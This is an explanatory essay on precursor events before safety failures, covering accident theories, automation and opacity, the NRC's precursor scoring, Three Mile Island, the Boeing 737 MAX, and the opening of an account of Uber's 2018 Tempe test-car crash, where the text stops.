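# Precursor events in AI safety failures: how organisational, human and technical factors combine before an incident

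## What a precursor event is, and how theories of accidents explain the build-up

A precursor event is an observable occurrence that contains some, but not all, of the elements needed for an accident. The idea developed in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where one accident can kill many people but accidents are too rare for anyone to learn much by counting them, so engineers and social scientists studied smaller failures instead. They also expanded their focus from the machine to the sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and oversee it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI systems belong in the same category, and that the people who build them have mostly not learned from the older disasters.

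### The Challenger launch and the vocabulary of accidents

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. A rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of the solid-fuel booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the night before the launch had been unusually cold.

Kroll and colleagues recount that people on several teams at NASA and its contractors knew the seal could fail in this way. Boosters from earlier flights had come back with scorched rings. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through the first ring in one joint before the backup ring stopped it. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay, but their managers overruled them.

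Each scorched ring was a precursor event because one element of the accident had occurred (hot gas reaching a seal) but another had not (gas getting past both rings). The flight of April 1985 was also a near miss, which is a precursor event that stops just short of harm through luck or a late recovery. In *The Opportunity of Precursors* (2004), James Bagian, who ran patient safety for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, prefers the term "close call" and distinguishes luck ("good fortune") from recovery (a "good catch"). The distinction matters because a good catch is evidence that a safeguard works, whereas good fortune is evidence that the safeguards had run out.

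A hazard is a state of the system from which harm can follow, whether or not it does. A fuelled shuttle with a crew aboard and a joint that the cold could open was a hazard for as long as it stood on the pad, whereas a precursor event happens at a particular time. The joint's design was a latent condition, a weakness that earlier decisions had created and that did no harm until it combined with other factors. "Contributory factor" is the broadest term and covers any condition, decision or action that made the accident more likely or more severe but was not enough to cause it on its own. The joint, the cold night, the scattered knowledge and the overruled objection were all contributory factors.

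"Root cause" is a troublesome term. It usually means the factor that an investigator would have to remove to stop the accident from happening again. In the Challenger accident the O-ring is the obvious candidate, but replacing it would not have fixed whatever led NASA to discount what its own people knew. Bagian, whose department routinely analysed root causes, found that there was "seldom a single cause". He also has some sympathy for the managers. In any large project people voice doubts at the last minute, often to protect themselves from blame, and someone has to ask what data support those doubts. After an accident, hindsight bias (the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once its outcome is known) makes the doubt that proved right stand out from all the others.

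### A broad definition and a narrow one

In 2003 the US National Academy of Engineering brought together people from the aerospace, aviation, chemical, health care and nuclear industries to discuss how to use precursors. In *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), the academy's committee deliberately defined precursors broadly, as "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". This definition includes equipment failures and human errors inside an organisation, and earthquakes and hurricanes outside it. For the Challenger accident, it includes the scorched rings, the cold night, the design of the joint and the argument on the eve of the launch. The committee wanted to keep actual events separate from general background such as an organisation's culture, which may change the odds of an accident without belonging to any particular accident scenario.

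*Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (John Carroll, 2004), a chapter of the same volume, uses a stricter definition. Precursors are "events that must occur for an accident to happen in a given scenario" and that have not led to one so far. This excludes conditions, as well as any event the accident could have happened without. An organisation can count the events that remain, and Carroll usefully treats each one as a test of the safeguards, which either stop the sequence or fail to. But because the definition depends on "a given scenario", someone must already have imagined the accident. If nobody has written the scenario down, an event that belongs to it is not a precursor, or at least nobody can recognise it as one.

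Some organisations, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have used a still narrower definition that covers only events above a set severity. The National Academy of Engineering committee gives the complete failure of one safety system, or the partial failure of two, as an example of such a threshold. But the committee also conceded that a precise definition may be impossible for new or immature technologies, and for systems that have not had a quantitative risk analysis. Most AI systems fit both descriptions. The definition at the head of this section therefore borrows from each side. It requires an observable occurrence, as Carroll does, so a bad design counts as a latent condition and a bad culture as a contributory factor, but it does not require that anyone foresaw the scenario.

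### What happens before an accident

None of these definitions explains where precursors come from, or why people who see them so often do nothing. The main theories of accidents offer different explanations, and the theory an organisation uses affects where it looks for precursors.

Barry Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, examined the public inquiries into three disasters to find out how large-scale failures to use information occur in organisations. He found common features: rigid beliefs within the institution, "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real one, and disregarded complaints from outsiders. In his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he used the term "incubation period" for the time in which warning events pile up unnoticed or misread. An organisation has accepted beliefs about its hazards and rules for avoiding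 them. When events do not fit those beliefs, people overlook them or explain them away, sometimes for years, until something happens that nobody can explain away. The factors can persist without being hidden; *Disaster Incubation*, a short essay on the idea, places them in "a context of neglect or fatalism".

For Turner, an event is a precursor if it conflicts with what the organisation officially believes about the danger, and its severity hardly matters. A manager who accepted this would write down what the organisation believes cannot happen, look for small exceptions, and take outside complaints seriously because outsiders do not share those beliefs. However, Turner's evidence came from inquiries into disasters. Many organisations must have ignored the same sort of anomaly without coming to harm, and nobody held an inquiry into them.

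In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow, another sociologist, traced accidents to two properties of a technology's structure. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, leaving little time to stop and think. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine into a large one. Stephen Turner writes in *Normal Accidents of Expertise* (2010) that these failures interact in a way that nobody could anticipate and that people cannot easily understand or correct. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because the system, as built, can produce them, not because they are frequent.

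On Perrow's account, a precursor would be a pair of minor faults that affect each other when everyone assumed they could not. Finding one such pair does little to predict the next accident, which will probably involve a different pair. An organisation can more usefully watch the system's structure, meaning which subsystems share a part or a supply and which steps leave no time to intervene. Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow but reject the fatalism that people often take from him. They call it a misconception that Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger were freak results of unforeseeable interactions, because people knew of the hazards beforehand and organisations did not act. Both claims can be true of the same accident. Before Challenger, people at NASA knew that the seal was weak in the cold, but they did not know which launch would destroy a shuttle.

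The psychologist James Reason built his theory on this gap between a known weakness and an unknown trigger. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, which are errors and violations by front-line staff that cause immediate harm, from latent failures, whose effects lie dormant until a local event triggers them. (Latent failures are now usually called latent conditions. Reason also called them "resident pathogens", after the microbes that a healthy body carries.) Latent failures originate mostly with designers, senior managers and regulators, and people in higher positions can create more of them. Layers of safeguards stand between a mistake and its consequences, so an accident needs a path through all of them at the same time. The theory became famous through the image of a hazard passing through the holes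 in stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Researchers disagree about whether the holes open and close at random, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* claims.

Challenger is one of Reason's examples, with the cold night as the local trigger. He thought it virtually impossible to foresee all such triggers. Latent conditions are a better target because they are present on any ordinary working day, and someone with access and knowledge can find them. A precursor is a problem that passes through one or two layers of defence before another stops it, and it is useful mainly because it shows which layers have holes. The remedy should address the type of failure, such as poor training, and not just the unsafe act that exposed it. Reason observed that most organisations collect data on accidents and injuries, which arrive too late, and that few have a way to collect information about latent conditions.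 Reason (2000) later presented doctors with a choice between a "person approach", which blames individuals for forgetfulness or inattention, and a "system approach", which works on the conditions around them.

Reason's numbers came from the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had traced 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984 to 387 root causes, of which 52% were human performance problems, 33% were design deficiencies and 7% were manufacturing deficiencies. Reason concluded that people had created at least 92% of the causes, but that operators had initiated only about 8%. The second figure looks fragile because it depends on counting only failures to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance problems, and attributing poor training and miscommunication to the organisation. An analyst who assigned responsibility differently would get a different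 figure. Reason also wrote that the pathogen idea was "far from being a workable theory" and that it would fail if investigators could identify latent conditions only after an accident.

Reason's model is rather static, with holes that already exist and one day line up. Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained why the number of holes should grow each year. People have some freedom in how they do any job, and they experiment within it. Management pushes them towards lower cost, and they themselves drift towards less effort. On a map of possible ways of working, one boundary marks economic failure, another marks an unacceptable workload, and a third marks the limit of safe operation. The two pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

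Rasmussen argued that when several safeguards back each other up, breaching one does no visible harm and speeds up the work. The breach becomes routine, and under cost pressure the safeguards decay together. How close one person is to the boundary also depends on what people in other departments have already given up. His main illustration is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment that increased the vessel's load, truck companies sent excess loads, passenger managers allowed too many passengers, and operations managers pressed for time and moved the ship to a harbour with an unsuitable berth. Each decision made sense locally, but nobody involved could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen therefore distrusted the phrase "root cause". He argued that without the act that triggered the accident, some other act would very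 likely have triggered it on another day.

For Rasmussen, the typical precursor is therefore a breached safeguard with no consequence, which is also the easiest to miss because it looks like efficiency. He expected wider safety margins to give limited help, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps pushing them. He preferred to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise coping there. This requires a boundary that someone can locate, as an engineer can by calculation for a ship's stability.

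Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a similar drift with a different cause. In what she called the normalisation of deviance, an organisation comes to accept a departure from its own standard because nothing bad has followed. The shuttle's O-ring seals were not meant to scorch. When they did, engineers studied the scorching and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again and came back. The flight then counted as evidence for their judgement. After a few rounds of this, people expected scorching within certain limits. This can happen without anyone cutting corners, which is the main difference from Rasmussen's account, where the drift comes from saving money and effort. Kroll and colleagues stress that Vaughan traced the process to particular social, organisational, political and economic conditions, which together obscured safety concerns well beyond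 the O-ring.

Vaughan adds that repetition can weaken a precursor as a warning. Engineers may be alarmed by the first scorched ring but treat the seventh as routine data. An organisation that wants to guard against this has to track when its limits last moved, in which direction, and whether the reason was new analysis or just another uneventful flight. People often use her phrase, "normalisation of deviance", more loosely. Bagian applies it to aviation before the late 1940s, when crashes were regarded as a normal part of doing business, though it is not clear what standard anyone had departed from. His figures do show that an accepted level of loss can change. The US Navy lost about 54 aircraft per 100,000 flying hours in 1950 and about two by 1996, after it adopted a systematic approach to safety.

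Like Rasmussen, the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. She gave up the picture of failures travelling through layers. The controls may be technical devices, procedures, managers or regulators, and an accident happens when together they do not keep the system out of hazardous states. An accident can therefore happen even though no component has failed. Kroll and colleagues, who follow her approach, mention a machine-learning model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill patients were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had bias explicitly in mind and still did not see it. No part had broken, and a check of whether the model estimated costs correctly would presumably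 have found nothing wrong.

In Leveson's terms, a precursor is an entry into a hazardous state that happens to end without loss, or a sign that someone is controlling the system based on a false picture of it. The assumptions behind each control need watching because designers tend to assume a smaller range of behaviours than the real system can reach. Behaviour outside that range deserves attention even when it does no harm. The analyst has to name the unacceptable losses and work back to the hazards in advance, which is difficult and is a weakness the method shares with Carroll's definition.

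### What automation leaves to people

All of these theories include people among the safeguards, such as an operator who notices a problem and steps in. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation makes this role harder. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

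Automation removes operators' chance to practise the skills they need when they take over from it. Manual control deteriorates with disuse. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target, and a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now do the same. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, since people acquire it by acting and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over from an automatic system in an emergency has no such time. The emergency is also likely to be unusual, so an operator whose skills have faded has to do a job that requires more skill than average.

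Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Later researchers use the term "automation complacency" for the decline in a person's attention to a machine that usually works. The term is somewhat unfair to operators if, as Bainbridge argued, sustained monitoring for rare faults is humanly impossible.

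Her paper also explains how automation can hide precursors. An automatic controller corrects for small disturbances, so it also compensates for a slowly growing fault. The readings stay normal, and no trend appears until the fault is beyond control. She advised that automatic systems should "fail obviously" and should also monitor unusual movements in the variables they control. She concluded that the most successful systems, those that rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training. A company that bought the automation to save on staff may be reluctant to make that investment.

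### Opacity

A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot see what it is doing or why. This problem is older than machine learning. James Reason pointed out that elaborate safeguards make a system opaque to its controllers, who become increasingly remote from the process they nominally govern. A plant with many automatic protections can absorb several faults without any visible sign of them.

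Bainbridge found a second source in the computer's decisions. Companies install a computer because it can take more factors into account than a person can, and do so faster, so no operator can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, human judgement is a poor test of the result. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her solution was to make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person could follow, even if that made it less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagreed with the computer could not trace its reasoning back to the point of disagreement.

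Her computer followed rules that a programmer had written down, and an investigator with enough time could read them after an accident. In a learned model, developers set up a training procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the model does well on examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules, so an investigator has no text to compare the behaviour with, either during the event or afterwards. Developers instead have a record of how the model did on the tests they thought to run. Kroll and colleagues regard such scores as properties of a component, which do not establish that the system around it is safe. They add that a large general-purpose model seems simple only because it is a single component. It combines many parts, inputs and human choices that an older system would have kept separate and open to inspection.

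Carroll observed that people can recognise a precursor only if they share an understanding of what is normal. Nuclear operators developed that understanding over decades. When he wrote, a typical plant formally identified more than 2,000 problems a year, 90% of which it would have ignored a decade earlier. With a learned model, even the developers are often unsure what counts as normal. An odd answer may be a harmless quirk or a sign of a tendency that will do damage in another setting, and developers usually cannot tell which by reading the model's parameters.

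Kroll and colleagues think AI systems are less novel and easier to assess than people often assume, because one can study risk at the level of the whole system without knowing how each component works inside. They have a point, since nobody needs to understand a model's internals to find out who approved its release, who reads the complaints, or what pressure the team was under. Turner and Vaughan would expect to find most of the warning signs among these organisational factors. Rasmussen's remedy is harder to apply to AI. He wanted people to see the boundary of safe operation while they worked near it, but the developers of a learned model know that boundary only at the points they have tested.

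## Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX: estimating how close a warning event came to disaster

An organisation that collects precursor events soon has more than it can investigate, so it needs a way to decide which came closest to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used probabilities to do this since 1979. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a related method after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018. In both industries, the estimate depended heavily on how likely the people at the controls were to react correctly, which was the probability analysts knew least about.

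### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse, then at Three Mile Island

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. The hot water then passes through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water called feedwater. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top of this tank opens, and it should close again once the pressure drops. If the valve sticks open, the reactor loses cooling water until someone closes a second valve, the block valve, in the same pipe.

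On 24 September 1977 the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor about six months old. According to NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a false signal in a control system shut a feedwater valve, one steam generator lost its water, and reactor pressure rose. The relief valve received nine open and close signals in 40 seconds, according to NRC records, and after one of them it stayed open. A relay was missing from its control circuit. The operator shut the reactor down by hand, and about a minute later the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps that inject water.

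The crew then misread the state of the reactor. With the pressure so low, water began to boil elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser. The level in the pressuriser rose to its maximum while the system as a whole was losing water. The President's Commission that later investigated Three Mile Island found that the Davis-Besse operators had improperly interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they relied on that rising level. The operator took about 25 minutes to realise that the relief valve was open and to close the block valve. NRC staff recorded that pressure had fallen from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch. The reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power, so its core had little heat to remove, and the event did no serious harm.

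Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a feedwater pump failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both this reactor and the one at Davis-Besse, but this one was running close to full power. The relief valve opened and stuck. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *three mile island incident summary 28 mar 79* describes how the valve discharged water for more than two hours while control room instruments made it look as if the valve was closed and the reactor was receiving too much water. The operators did not replace the lost water, and part of the core melted. Nobody was killed or injured. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

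Davis-Besse filed a report on the event with the regulator on 7 October 1977, two weeks after it happened, and engineers at Babcock & Wilcox knew enough about it to worry. The National Academy of Engineering committee therefore cannot be quite right that the plant's management had learned from the event internally but had shared the information with nobody outside the plant. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked the company to give operators more precise instructions, telling them to stop the emergency injection only when pressure and temperature had returned to normal, or when a different set of pumps had been supplying enough water for some time. The President's Commission concluded that this warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. It also found that relief valves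 had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island, and that the company had not told its customers.

So the information existed but never reached the people who needed it. Even with it, an engineer might not have drawn the right conclusion. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, counts every earlier stuck valve as a precursor to a core meltdown. He adds that few if any reactor engineers at the time would have believed that operators could miss the symptoms of an open valve, or that they would cut the flow of water to a reactor that was short of it. An engineer who trusted operators to avoid those mistakes would have seen nine valve failures that were each followed by a recovery.

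### Turning an event into a probability

In 1978, a committee reviewing the first large study of reactor risk recommended that the NRC analyse precursors using that study's methods. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), written by a manager at the laboratory that supports the programme, describes how the early analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors.

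The programme asks how probable damage to the reactor core was, given what actually happened. If something disturbed the plant, such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of outside electricity, the analysts calculate a conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage | the disturbance and the failures that were observed)

If equipment was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the time it was unavailable. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event normally counts as a precursor if the calculated probability is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The agency calls it an "important" precursor from 10⁻⁴ and a "significant" one from 10⁻³, and it reports significant precursors to Congress.

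The threshold for disturbances is either one in a million or the plant's own probability of core damage after an unrecoverable loss of feedwater or of the condenser that carries away its waste heat, whichever is higher. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused an automatic shutdown and cut off outside power to some of the safety equipment. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the probability of core damage as 6 in a million. Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the event did not count as a precursor.

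Analysts get these numbers from an event tree, which starts from the disturbance and branches at each safeguard into success and failure. Each branch has a probability. The early analysts estimated the probability of failure by dividing the failures they had seen by the number of times the equipment had been called on. They multiplied the probabilities along each path that ended in core damage, then added the results. For a precursor, they set the probability of each failure that had happened to 1 and kept the ordinary probabilities for everything else. They also allowed for the chance that the crew would repair or work around a failure.

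A simplified calculation shows how this works. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a relief valve has stuck open, so its failure has a probability of 1. The core will be damaged only if the crew fails to close the block valve in time (a chance of 1 in 20) and the emergency injection also fails (1 in 100):

CCDP = 1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 × 10⁻⁴

This would be an important precursor. Now suppose that a crew that has missed the open valve will, half the time, also switch off the injection because the pressuriser looks full:

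CCDP = 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 × 10⁻²

The result is 50 times higher and well above the threshold for a significant precursor, even though the analyst has changed only the assumptions about the crew and not the reliability of any pump or valve.

The calculation is different for equipment that is out of order. Suppose a plant's chance of core damage is normally 2 in 100,000 a year, but rises to 12 in 100,000 a year while one pump is broken. If the pump is broken for a fifth of a year, the added chance of core damage is (12 − 2) × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000. The broken pump is a precursor even though nothing visible has happened at the plant.

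The second measure can also uncover danger that nobody noticed at the time. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the example of an emergency generator that fails its monthly test. Analysts may find that it had been unable to work since the previous successful test. If another generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant was without two generators for those five days, while its operators believed it was without only one. Analysts look for such overlaps in the plant's other reports, going back up to a year.

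### What the score for Davis-Besse left out

The NRC gives the Davis-Besse event of September 1977 a core damage probability of 10⁻³, just enough to count as significant. Several events from the same years score far higher. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, scores 0.4. An event at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, in which faulty instruments convinced operators that a steam generator had enough water when it was boiling dry, scores 0.3. An event at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 in April 1978, involving different valves, scores six times as high as the one at Davis-Besse. (The 1979 accident is not in the list because the core was actually damaged.) An official who ranked the events of the 1970s by these scores would have had good reasons to worry, but would have put the event most like the Three Mile Island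 accident near the bottom.

The low score is defensible, since the Davis-Besse crew did find the open valve and the reactor was at low power. But in the NRC analysis, a stuck valve led to core damage only if an operator failed to close the block valve, so the score depended on a judgement about how likely operators were to fail. As a rough check, if each of the nine earlier stuck valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants had carried the same 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a core, the chance that any of them would do so would have been about 1%. The accident happened the next time a valve stuck. It seems more likely that crews with misleading instruments and the wrong training failed at this task more often than the score implied than that the accident was bad luck.

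The programme still gives the regulator a consistent way to set aside the many events that deserve little attention. In 2024 plants filed 165 event reports, of which Hunter's colleagues screened out 141. The NRC identified ten precursors that year, including one for which the plant had filed no report. There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, and two of them carried about 65% of the total risk. An organisation that only counted precursors would have given each of those two the same weight as any of the other 72.

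### MCAS and the flight before the crash

Boeing's 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from the 1960s, entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier versions and sat further forward and higher on the wing. When the nose pointed steeply upwards, the engine housings produced extra lift, and the pilot's controls became lighter than certification rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically turned the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

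MCAS was conventional automation, not AI. Engineers wrote its rules rather than training it on data, and in both crashes it did what its designers had specified. It activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) appeared too high. It then moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. If the pilot countered with the electric trim switches, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and started again if the reading was still high. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

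*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this design came about. Boeing at first intended MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. That version could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and needed a second signal, from an acceleration sensor, to activate. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, made it about four times as strong and dropped the second signal. That same year, a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. As a result, most pilots who flew the aircraft did not know the system existed.

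Boeing's safety assessment assumed that the pilots would recognise an unwanted activation in normal flight and counter it within about four seconds, as they would any other runaway trim. Its engineers therefore classed the failure as "major", a middling category. If they had classed it as "catastrophic", certification rules would not have allowed a single broken sensor to cause it. The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

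In its final report of October 2019, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee described what happened when a sensor did fail. On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was second-hand, and an earlier repair had left it reading about 21 degrees too high. That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta. As it left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which is a stall warning. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. The captain eventually cut the electrical power to the stabiliser with a pair of switches, and the crew adjusted it by hand for the rest of the flight.

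This was a near miss, with the bad sensor, the misleading alarms and the repeated dives all present. The crew's recovery was a good catch in Bagian's sense, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log was incomplete. He reported that speed and altitude readings had disagreed, but not that the control column had shaken throughout the flight or that he had needed the cutout switches. Mechanics in Jakarta worked on the faults he had listed and released the aircraft.

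The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610, and the same alarms sounded. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without cutting the power to the stabiliser, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributory factors. The first was that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond turned out to be wrong, although they had followed industry guidelines.

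### The FAA's estimate

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. These reminded crews to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser moved when it should not. The directive described the symptoms but did not name MCAS, although Boeing told airlines about the system a few days later. Boeing began to rewrite the software, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying in the meantime.

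The FAA also formally estimated the danger in an analysis dated 3 December 2018, using its standard tool, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In outline, analysts estimate how many times a fault will occur over the remaining life of all the aircraft of a type, and multiply this by the chance that the fault will cause a fatal accident. NRC analysts make a similar calculation, but to estimate how close one past event came to core damage rather than how many accidents to expect in future. The FAA's analysts concluded that the 737 MAX fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left MCAS as it was.

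Over a service life of several decades, this comes to roughly one crash every two or three years. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, made the estimate public at a hearing in December 2019. He said the analysts had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds, despite all the alarms. If the estimate was a simple product of probabilities, it was proportional to the share of crews that failed. With one crew in ten failing instead of one in a hundred, the same arithmetic would give about 150 crashes. (This is only an illustration of how sensitive the result is, not a figure from the FAA.)

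The FAA treated the directive as a stopgap until Boeing finished the new software, which would take months rather than decades, and did not claim that 15 crashes would be acceptable. Only a few hundred of the several thousand aircraft that airlines had ordered were in service at the time, so the expected number of crashes during those months was well below one. The risk of waiting was small only if the figure for pilots was right, and the FAA had just seen a crew lose an aircraft. The House committee judged that the FAA should not have taken the risk.

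On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had begun to give false readings shortly after take-off, and MCAS had pushed the nose down. This crew did use the cutout switches, as the directive instructed. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. The electric trim came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, many other countries followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

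Investigators disagree about the crew's part in the second crash. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau blamed MCAS in its final report of December 2022. The US National Transportation Safety Board and its French counterpart accepted that MCAS had played a central part, but objected that the bureau had said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at high thrust. This dispute makes little difference to the FAA's estimate, which had to account for how real crews would behave in an emergency, including crews that made mistakes. Only one crew is known to have met the fault after the directive was issued, and it lost the aircraft, an outcome that should have had a 1 in 100 chance. Nobody had strong evidence for the 99% figure, although a single case cannot prove it wrong.

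### Why software and people are hard to put into the calculation

Sattison thinks the nuclear industry was uniquely placed to start a precursor programme, because the law already required plants to report every failure of a safety function and resident inspectors made failures difficult to hide. He also says an industry's risk analysis must be mature enough to give confidence that analysts have identified the possible accident sequences. An event that fits no known sequence may mean the risk model is inadequate. Such events were common even in the nuclear industry. For 1990, the programme reported 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts could not practicably evaluate.

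The method also requires a failure rate for each branch of the tree. Analysts can calculate one for valves and pumps by dividing failures by attempts, because these parts wear out and plants use thousands of similar ones. MCAS was software, which does not wear out, and it would have pushed the nose down every time it received the same inputs, so it had no failure rate in the ordinary sense. An analyst could estimate how often an angle-of-attack sensor breaks, but it was harder to judge whether the designers had handled all the situations that a broken sensor could create. Past flights are a poor guide to that, especially since the designers had changed MCAS during testing. Boeing's list of accident paths included an unwanted activation, but did not properly include one that kept repeating while the same bad reading set off several other alarms.

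People do vary from one occasion to the next, so a failure rate for them makes more sense, but it depends on the circumstances. A pilot who expects a trim failure in a simulator would probably respond differently from one who has just taken off with the column shaking and instruments that disagree. The rate also changes with training, what the manual says and the design of the alarms. At Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, the operators' mistake was close to what their training had prepared them to do. The training made the error more likely, so an analyst would have been wrong to ask how often a trained operator makes an error.

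Near misses are also inconclusive, and the National Academy of Engineering committee described them as "inherently ambiguous". The flight to Jakarta showed both that MCAS could force an airliner towards the ground and that a crew could save it. Someone who already trusted pilots to cope could take the safe landing as confirmation, and an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox could have read the Davis-Besse incident the same way.

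Boeing finally changed the software to limit what MCAS could do, rather than trying to improve the estimate of how pilots would react. The new version compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree by much. It activates only once for each genuine event, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

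## Uber's fatal test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Like Boeing, Uber had relied on a person to notice the automation's mistakes and correct them within seconds. That person, the woman in the driver's seat, spent about five of the six seconds before the crash looking down.

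The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's logs, the video from inside it and the operator's phone records. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the best account of what the car and its operator did. Outsiders know about the pressures inside Uber mostly from journalists, who worked from leaked documents and interviews with employees, and this information is less certain.

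### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radars, cameras and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Its software did all the driving on routes that the company had mapped. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and the usual goal of objects in that class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a person's path across the road if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

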